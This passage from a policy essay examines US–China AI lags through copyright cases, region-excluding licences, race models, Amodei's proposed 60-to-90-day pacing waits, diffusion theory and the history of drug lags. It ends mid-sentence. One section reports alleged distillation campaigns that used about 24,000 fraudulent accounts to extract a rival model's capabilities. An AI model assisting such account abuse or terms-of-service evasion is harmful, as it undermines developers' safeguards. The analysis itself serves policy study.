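The ruling doesn't settle whether companies may train chatbots on books and newspapers, because ROSS's system generated no text and only returned passages from existing opinions. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that the headnotes were less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner. Lawyers still expect other courts to test the reasoning soon, according to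 Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling seems most threatening to developers who train on a company's material to replace that company's product.

Meanwhile, the lawsuits continue. OpenAI has publicised 20 filings that urge a New York court to find that training is fair use (Esfandiari, 2026, *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training*). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month. This uncertainty probably favours the largest developers. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and continue operating, but ROSS shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and lost the appeal five years later.

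### Does a trained model contain copies?

Training a model abroad gives a developer little protection from copyright claims if the model itself counts as a copy of the works it was trained on, because the developer still has to bring the finished model into its home country.

In November 2025, British and German courts gave conflicting answers, within a week of each other, on whether an AI model can be an illegal copy of the works it was trained on. In the British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model's parameters do not store the pictures,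 but she later let Getty appeal on that point.

A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics, and that the text-and-data-mining exception to copyright did not cover them.

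The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because one concerned a model that did not store its training pictures and the other a model that had memorised particular texts. If courts keep this distinction, developers could protect themselves by reducing memorisation and would have less reason to worry about where they train their models.

German courts have been more relaxed about the collection of training data. In 2024 a court in Hamburg ruled that LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI research, could copy a photographer's picture without permission. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2025.

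### Has training moved to friendlier countries?

There is little sign that copyright exceptions for AI training have helped countries build leading models. Japan and Singapore have some of the clearest exceptions, yet neither has produced a model at the capability frontier. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States and China, which have no copyright exception written for AI training. Chips, electricity, money and experienced researchers evidently matter more.

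Stability AI's case shows that training a model outside a country with strict copyright rules can defeat a claim there, but not that the company trained abroad because of copyright. A London company might rent American servers because they are cheaper or available sooner. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in 2024, but this is also weak evidence that copyright rules affect where AI companies locate, since Japan is a large market for its products.

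Copyright rules may still have smaller effects that a ranking of the best models would miss. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé found in 2015 that data mining made up a smaller share of academic research in countries where researchers needed copyright owners' consent for it. Universities and small companies may be less able than large developers to move their work abroad or pay for lawyers. A better test would, like the drug study, compare where developers of all sizes trained their models before and after each change in the law, but companies seldom disclose this.

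### Secrets, and how they leak

Developers of closed models protect them mainly by keeping the parameters on their own servers and treating their training methods as trade secrets. But a 1985 survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. AI secrets may spread faster, because AI companies compete for the same few thousand researchers.

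Capabilities can also leak through distillation, which a rival can do with only ordinary customer accounts. The rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, and it can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Both methods save it much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

American companies usually forbid this in their terms of service, but the terms bind only customers who agree to them, and a Californian company may struggle to enforce them in China. Copyright offers little help, because American law requires a human author and so probably doesn't protect most of a chatbot's answers. ROSS lost because people had written Westlaw's headnotes. If a chatbot had written them without human help, Thomson Reuters would have had a much weaker case.

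The companies have therefore relied on blocking accounts and complaining to governments. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

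DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model when it taught smaller models to reason. Moonshot's alleged total of 3.4 million exchanges is about four times that and MiniMax's is about sixteen times, so both could have made a difference in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's own alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000. None of the three companies could have used these exchanges to replace the first stage of training, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2 processed more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's exchanges would add up to less than a thousandth of that.

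The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and used its findings to argue for stricter chip controls. In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If that is right, some distillation happens without the developer opening an account, because people publish chatbots' answers online.

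The best evidence that distillation matters to China's progress is indirect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, which is hard to explain by general progress alone. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had concentrated its distillation on coding, vision and tool use, and Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, did better on agent tasks than on cyberattacks or very hard mathematics. But customers also pay for these skills, so Moonshot would have worked on them anyway. Chinese developers have also published important methods of their own, which American companies are free to use.

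Distillation can't close the gap completely, because a rival needs access to the teacher model first. If an American company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and a rival then needs three months to collect answers, train a student model and release it, the rival will be at least five months behind through distillation. A building lag of four to eight months is consistent with heavy distillation, but also with independent work by developers who read the same papers.

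Cutting off rivals' access would be a better test. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the lag should grow once American companies block it effectively. But the United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, when The Business Times was already reporting a crackdown on distillation as a second threat to Chinese developers. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to know which measure caused it.

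### Licences that exclude whole regions

The owner of an open-weight model can still use the licence to refuse some people permission to use it. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence for the versions that could interpret images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The text-only versions remained available. Meta had earlier said it would withhold such image-capable models because European regulation was unpredictable. The exclusion covered all the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, because all of them could interpret images.

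The licence made an exception for end users of products that contained the model. A German consumer could therefore use an American company's app built on Llama 3.2, but a German start-up could not build a competing one, which put European developers at a disadvantage.

The best-known Chinese developers have used more permissive licences. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Alibaba used the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for its Qwen3 models three months later. Moonshot asked commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name only if they had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

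But a developer's nationality does not reliably predict its licence terms. In January 2025 Tencent, another Chinese company, excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, a model that generates 3D objects. That August OpenAI, an American company, released open-weight models under Apache 2.0, which permits use worldwide.

An exclusion matters little when there are good substitutes. A start-up in Berlin that could not use Llama 3.2 in September 2024 could choose Pixtral, which the French company Mistral had released under Apache 2.0 two weeks earlier, or one of Alibaba's smaller models. The start-up would have had hardly any lag in getting the capability, even though its access to Meta's model lagged. If American companies exclude a region and Chinese ones don't, the main effect may be that the region builds more on Chinese models.

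Licence exclusions also work best on people who were unlikely to cause trouble, such as hospital staff whose lawyers read the licence. Criminals will download the files regardless. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters, since a training process generates them automatically. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only those who agreed to it.

### How far do the drug results apply to AI?

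The evidence on drug patents doesn't carry over very far to general chatbots. Patents made a difference to drug companies because each launch was expensive. Cockburn and colleagues note that if the cost of entering a country were negligible, only differences in demand would decide where a technology spread. A chatbot's owner has to deal with local law, languages and payments, but it doesn't need clinical trials or a sales force in every country. Bard was open in about 180 countries and territories within months of its launch, while half of the drugs in their study reached 18 countries or fewer in up to twenty years.

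Open-weight models are also easier to copy than drugs, because a firm that copies a drug needs a factory and usually regulatory approval, while someone who downloads a model usually needs neither. Stronger rights over such models would therefore do little to attract sellers, and would mainly block people who could otherwise start using the models the same day.

Like drug companies, some developers of closed models are reluctant to sell where they expect customers to copy their products. When Anthropic barred companies under Chinese ownership in September 2025, one of its stated concerns was that they could use distillation to improve their own models. The evidence on patent reform may also apply to AI. A company that doesn't trust a country's protections can still sell answers there from its servers at home, but it will hesitate to place its model's parameters or research staff in that country.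 Weak protection could therefore lengthen the country's building lag without delaying its residents' access.

The drug results apply best to products that need approval and preparation in each country, such as the diagnostic model in the hospital example. The first seller pays for most of that work and competitors can then enter more cheaply, so a company may decide that a small market isn't worth entering first. A temporary exclusive contract could bring the model there sooner, though probably at a higher price. Governments could also make entry cheaper by accepting one another's tests, as Cockburn and his co-authors suggest for drugs. That would make the market more attractive without keeping competitors out.

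## Do lags make countries race?

The main safety argument for wanting careful countries and companies to lead in AI is that a developer that is ahead can spend time on safety and still finish first. This implies that a shrinking lead is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

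But a lead results in more caution only if the leader chooses to use it that way, and how cautious the leader can be depends on what the developers behind it do.

### A lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race that a lot of later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

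A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − E, where E is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − E), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The runner-up has no reason to compete as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − E), so the most safety the leader can afford is

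s = Δ / E,

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader takes half of the full precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead pays for complete safety.

In this model, a lead of 1 is just enough for a country to take full precautions without falling behind. We can therefore convert a real lead to the model's scale by dividing it by the time full precautions would take. A seven-month lead becomes 2.3 if the precautions take three months, but only about 0.2 if they take three years. People who agree on the size of the American lead can still disagree about whether it is long enough, because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

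### More rivals and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. When µ is high, differences in skill matter more than differences in caution. If µ is low enough that no team ever chooses complete safety, the chance of disaster with n teams is

- 1 − µ / (En) if the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own
- 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(En − E + 1)) if each team knows only its own
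- 1 − µ / (E(n + 1)) if every team knows everyone's.

The examples below come from these formulas and their extensions to higher values of µ.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

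Teams that know nothing are the safest, because they have no reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to think so. But knowing about rivals can also lower the risk. When enmity is moderate (second row), the risk is 56% if teams know only about themselves and 42% if they also know about their rivals.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader has less room to take precautions without losing its lead. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from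 two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

American companies also race each other. Google's best model passed OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index within four months of GPT-5's release. An American company that stops for three months may stay ahead of China but lose its lead over another American company. The United States can use its lead for safety only if its developers slow down together.

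In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) questions whether caution slows developers at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If better precautions prevent setbacks like these, a developer that slows down might lose no time overall. This seems plausible for small amounts of caution, but much less so for a delay of a year.

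### When nobody can be sure of winning

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a state can then greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

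Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which has two very hostile states, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. They also find that the risk rises when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each state's own caution then protects it less. AI fits this case better than one where only the winner's technology is dangerous, because a developer in second place can also release or lose control of a dangerous model.

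Their historical examples show how beliefs about a rival can matter more than its real position. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme and set off no race with its rivals. They chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases can't test it. American hostility towards the Soviet Union might have produced the same build-up even with perfect information.

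Anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, but Chinese officials have to guess what American companies are using internally. If they overestimate those hidden models, they could either rush or conclude that the race is already lost.

Which of these a country chooses may depend on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A capable state slightly behind a bitter rival uses the technology while it is still risky, and the danger falls if that state catches up. So a longer lead doesn't always make a race safer, because moving a rival from level to slightly behind can increase the danger.

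There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the player would have a setback if they won or tied, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%.

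The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 60% limit as with a 90% limit, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just done so. When both players had last chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis excluded players' first choices. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, and somewhat stronger evidence that people copy a reckless rival. Neither result is much evidence about governments, which have advisers and months to decide.

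### What would a 60-day wait cost?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and that developers could take more time without giving up the American lead if they coordinated. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, including a speed limit on this kind of self-improvement.

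The speed limit, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is a waiting period. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The company's researchers could keep using their older models in the meantime.

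Anthropic has promised to try a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short and compares the delay to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the edge of a canyon in thick fog.

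The simplest way to measure the effect of these waits is to divide them by the lead. The table uses two of Epoch AI's estimates of the lead, the 7-month average for 2023 to 2025 and the more generous 4-month figure for early 2026. It assumes that each day of waiting shortens the lead by a day.

| Wait | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 12% |
| 60 days | 29% | 50% |
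| 90 days | 43% | 75% |

On these figures, the United States would still be ahead after one 90-day wait, but two waits would use up most of the longer lead and exceed the shorter one.

The assumption that a day's wait costs a day of lead is probably too pessimistic for a single wait, since research continues. Anthropic also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that delay at six weeks and estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. (Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.)

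Repeated waits add up, though. Lifland also modelled a 60 to 90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a company's models. It delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their original pace, the white-collar delay would use up 50% to 71% of a 7-month lead, or 88% to 125% of a 4-month lead. These figures are medians from one group's model and have very wide ranges, so they suggest only roughly that the delay would be months rather than weeks or years.

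Several things could make the true cost lower or higher:

- *Unreleased models.* If American companies hold back more models than Chinese ones, the real lead is longer than the published one and each wait uses up less of it. The wait also says nothing about sales, so a company could earn money from the new model while its own researchers were waiting to use it.
- *Rivals who also wait.* If China adopted the same rule, the wait would cost the United States nothing. Even without an agreement, Chinese developers who learn from American models would have to wait for some of their material.
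- *Faster progress.* If AI makes American research twice as fast and Chinese research no faster, a given number of months of American progress takes Chinese developers twice as long to match. But the wait restricts exactly the use of AI that would produce this advantage.

The last point makes the forward-looking lag described earlier more informative than the backward-looking one. If a Chinese model matches Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, as scaling01 projects, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only 18% to 27% of the lead.

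Parrack argues that months are the wrong measure of the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally good AI. At that rate, it could make up for a three-month wait in a little over three months.

This is a good reason to think the United States can recover from a short delay, but the 1.9 figure should be treated with caution. If American companies already had that advantage, their lead should have grown steadily, and it hasn't. Copying may be part of the reason. Parrack accepts that China could erase the lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters, and argues that one benefit of slowing down is having time to improve security.

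CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also disputes the use of national totals, arguing that the relevant measure is whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the largest American training runs. CSIS thinks China can for now, but expects this to get much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

The deeper disagreement is about how much caution is necessary. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that there are other ways to slow it down and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable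 precautions.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, more than any plausible lead over China would allow, and that the United States should therefore pause soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. In terms of the first model, Lifland wants to reduce the need for a lead, while Amodei wants to use one. Even Amodei's more optimistic figure of a year or two is longer than any estimate of the current lead, so the lead is long enough for a 90-day wait but not for a year or two unless China slows down too. Amodei also proposes coordination with China.

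### Does it matter who gets there first?

The race models assume that whoever finishes first gains enormously. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this assumption is usually wrong for economic power. He argues that the countries that rose furthest in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whether or not they had invented it.

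*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding, summarises his historical evidence. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many engineers, some trained at mechanics' institutes, who could put machines to use across different industries. Germany later had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States became more productive by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy, and the United States, not Japan, had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

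Ding also tested the idea on a larger group of countries, using data on the training of software engineers and the spread of computers. In his theory, a broad base of people with ordinary engineering skills matters most. This base takes decades to build, and a few months' lead in research does little to replace it.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) argued that China has a "diffusion deficit". He split the indicators in a global innovation index for 2020 into those that measure a country's ability to invent things and those that measure its ability to spread them. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the United States at 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

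The United States also leads in his other figures. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese share. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and China had 29.

All these data predate ChatGPT, and the index measures technology in general. Ding's testimony repeated an assessment that China was years, not months, behind in language models, which is no longer true. That change concerns innovation, so it doesn't refute his claim about diffusion, but it shows how quickly a Chinese weakness can disappear. Chinese firms may find it easier to adopt AI through a phone app than it was to move their records to the cloud.

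The reviewers in *Asia Policy* mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention. Their objections concern what follows from that:

- Daniel Drezner says the theory explains the past better than the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If power shifts begin decades before they are visible, politicians also have little reason to act on them.
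- Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions spread technology well before he looks at who succeeded. They also ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.
- David Kang doubts that computers explain Japan's failure to overtake the United States. Japan had far fewer people, whereas China could match the American economy with a quarter of its income per person.

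Ding replies to Drezner that patent data can help identify general-purpose technologies early. He replies to Kang that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy peaked at 71% of the size of America's, while China's is now at around 65%. This shows that Japan was a serious rival, but not that slow computerisation stopped it. With so few great powers to compare, the historical record may not be enough to settle the question.

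Wei and Solingen's question is the most important one for AI. If AI systems can install themselves, a country may not need a generation of engineers to spread them. It would need access to the best systems, and early access would matter much more than it did for machine tools.

Ding limits his argument to long-run economic growth. He told the Senate that being first may matter more for military power or control of supply chains. A government that worries mainly about cyberattacks can therefore accept his theory and still want to reach the frontier first. But if a government's main concern is growth, the theory suggests that a 90-day wait would do little harm. Ding drew a similar conclusion in 2023, when he told the Senate that fears of China racing ahead should not stop the United States from regulating AI.

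### A race to deploy

If power goes to the countries that use AI most widely, governments have less reason to hurry its development and more reason to hurry its use. In the hospital example, country B's hospital took six months to prepare for the model. A minister who wanted to overtake country A might press the hospital to do it in two.

Governments are pushing adoption. China's AI Plus plan, from August 2025, aims for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A month earlier, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. According to JPMorganChase, China is betting on wide adoption and cheap, "good enough" open models, while the United States is betting on superior capability.

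China may struggle to win its bet, because a country with excellent models can lack the chips to run them for everyone who wants them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put China's share of computing capacity at 12%, compared with 77% for the United States, and argued that the shortage limits both broad use at home and sales of AI services abroad.

Some American developers also want their own side to deploy faster. In a post on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic calls for democracies to speed up adoption and for tighter controls on China. OpenAI also wants governments to promote adoption. Both companies would gain from wider adoption whether or not there is a race.

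Microsoft's adoption rankings give politicians another score to improve, and a country can climb them by adding users without using AI well.

Europe's plans look less like part of a race. The European Commission's plan to reduce technological dependence on American suppliers predates the June directive. A government with that aim might even slow adoption while it waits for a European product.

Targets and export programmes show that countries compete over deployment, but not that any country has given up safety to do so. Better evidence would be a case where a regulator shortened its tests because another country was ahead. There are two reasons to expect a deployment race to be milder than a race at the frontier. A country that deploys AI a year late can still gain from it, so a small lead is less decisive. And when a hospital uses a bad diagnostic model, most of the harm falls on its own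 patients, which gives its government a reason to be careful. This may not be enough, since players in the race experiment often chose Unsafe even though they bore the risk themselves.

### Do restrictions lengthen a lead or provoke rivals?

If a lead lets a country be more cautious, its government can try to extend that lead by denying rivals chips and models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July 2026, arguing that Chinese companies were closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic also argues that the US would be better placed to work with China on safety if it had defended its advantage in computing power.

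Most of the evidence that controls can lengthen a lead concerns chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took effect. According to the AI Futures Project, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is still far behind because the most advanced chips require machines that only one Dutch company can make, and catching up will take years. Moonshot's reported fear of longer gaps between its models is also consistent with this. But Epoch AI's figures show no clear widening in the year after CNAS's July 2025 forecast.

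But restrictions give a rival a reason to develop its own supply. The United States stopped selling nuclear fuel to South Africa, which nevertheless had six bombs by 1990. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar argument about Huawei's chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the idea behind the controls, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins and everyone else loses. If Chinese leaders come to believe this because American policy is based on it, the controls will have made them more determined to race.

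These arguments are compatible because they concern different periods. Controls can delay Chinese developers by several months now while also helping a Chinese chip industry that removes the advantage in ten years. If the most dangerous period for AI comes in the next two or three years, as the AI Futures Project expects, the short-term effect matters more.

But a longer lead makes a race safer only if enmity doesn't grow with it. In the first model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If controls raise the lead from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 83% to 75%. Controls that work only partly could also leave China in the position that *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes as most dangerous, capable enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win otherwise.

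A leading country can also bargain with its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the lagging country promises not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can enforce itself because each side loses something by breaking it. When the prize for winning is very large, however, the deal works only for some sizes of gap, so a government that uses controls to change the gap may also gain or lose the chance of an agreement.

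## Does a lag give a country time to prepare?

A country that adopts a technology late can learn from the harm the technology has done elsewhere, but only if somebody notices and reports the harm and the country acts on the report. Medicine provides the best evidence, because researchers have measured both what patients lost by waiting for new drugs and the harm they avoided. The lesson applies fairly well to AI that a country chooses to use, such as a diagnostic model, but much less well to AI that attackers abroad can use against it.

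### Thalidomide and the American drug lag

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking for better evidence of its safety. During the delay, she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she asked whether it could also harm a fetus. In November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to the birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it within weeks. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States, where the American company had given doctors samples for trials.

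Canada also got thalidomide late but gained much less from the delay. Sales there began in April 1961, three and a half years after West Germany's. They continued until March 1962, three months after West Germany and Britain had stopped. More than 100 Canadian children were born with defects from the drug. The Canadian authorities could have acted up to three months earlier on a warning that other countries had already heeded.

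In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the older law. American patients then began to wait longer than British ones for new drugs. *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs each country introduced between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States, and most of those that reached both countries at different times came to Britain first. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

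The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's cost to patients in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and Peltzman calculated that the loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the roughly $5 billion patients spent on drugs each year. Peltzman attributed the decline to the law, but it had other causes too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not have the American law.

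Early comparisons could also miss harm that nobody had yet noticed. British doctors began prescribing practolol, a heart drug, in 1970, and it damaged some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Britain had a national scheme for reporting side effects, but doctors hardly used it to report the eye damage until the ophthalmologist Peter Wright described the condition in 1975. Hundreds of reports followed. The FDA never approved practolol, so the lag protected American patients from harm that Wardell could not have counted in 1973.

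Later research had better data because the American lag shrank after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000. *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag* (Olson, 2013) found that Americans reported more serious side effects from drugs that had spent less time on foreign markets before reaching the US. Countries that launch drugs early therefore do seem to suffer some harm that later ones avoid, but for most drugs, waiting does more harm than it prevents.

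### What could a late adopter of AI learn?

The hospital in country B, which starts using a diagnostic model in month 30, is in a similar position to American patients in the 1960s. Waiting helps it if hospitals in country A record the tumours that the model misses and publish the results. If they fix these errors without reporting them, as British doctors in effect did with practolol, the hospital in B learns little however long it waits.

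AI is harder to learn about than a drug for two reasons. Thalidomide was the same molecule in 1961 as in 1957, but a developer may replace its AI model several times in 30 months, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the one B buys. A model's performance also depends on local conditions. If B's scanners are ten years older than A's, a model that worked well in A for years could fail in B.

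A country can largely protect itself from a harmful drug or a bad diagnostic model by not approving it. Refusing to approve a model that can break into computer networks doesn't protect the country from attackers who use it, so a lag helps only if the country builds defences before attackers get the capability.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to permanently stop dangerous AI from spreading would fail and would threaten people's freedom. Any given AI ability gets cheaper over time, she notes, so something that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could guard the large stocks, but eventually they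 would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes instead making the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A capability first appears in a closed model. The developer warns the people who need to know and may give them the model, and they find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Then cheaper or open-weight models reach the same level, and attackers gain the capability too. The buffer is long enough if defenders finish the important fixes before attackers gain it.

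Toner suggests two ways to give countries more time to prepare. Developers can delay open releases of dangerous capabilities, or researchers can forecast those capabilities earlier, so that preparations begin before any model has them. Acting on forecasts raises what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

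The same framework appears in a more general form in work by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In other words, they take it as fixed how many people have the capability and ask what else could change. Their measures fall into three groups, which we can illustrate with a criminal gang that wants to use AI to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom:

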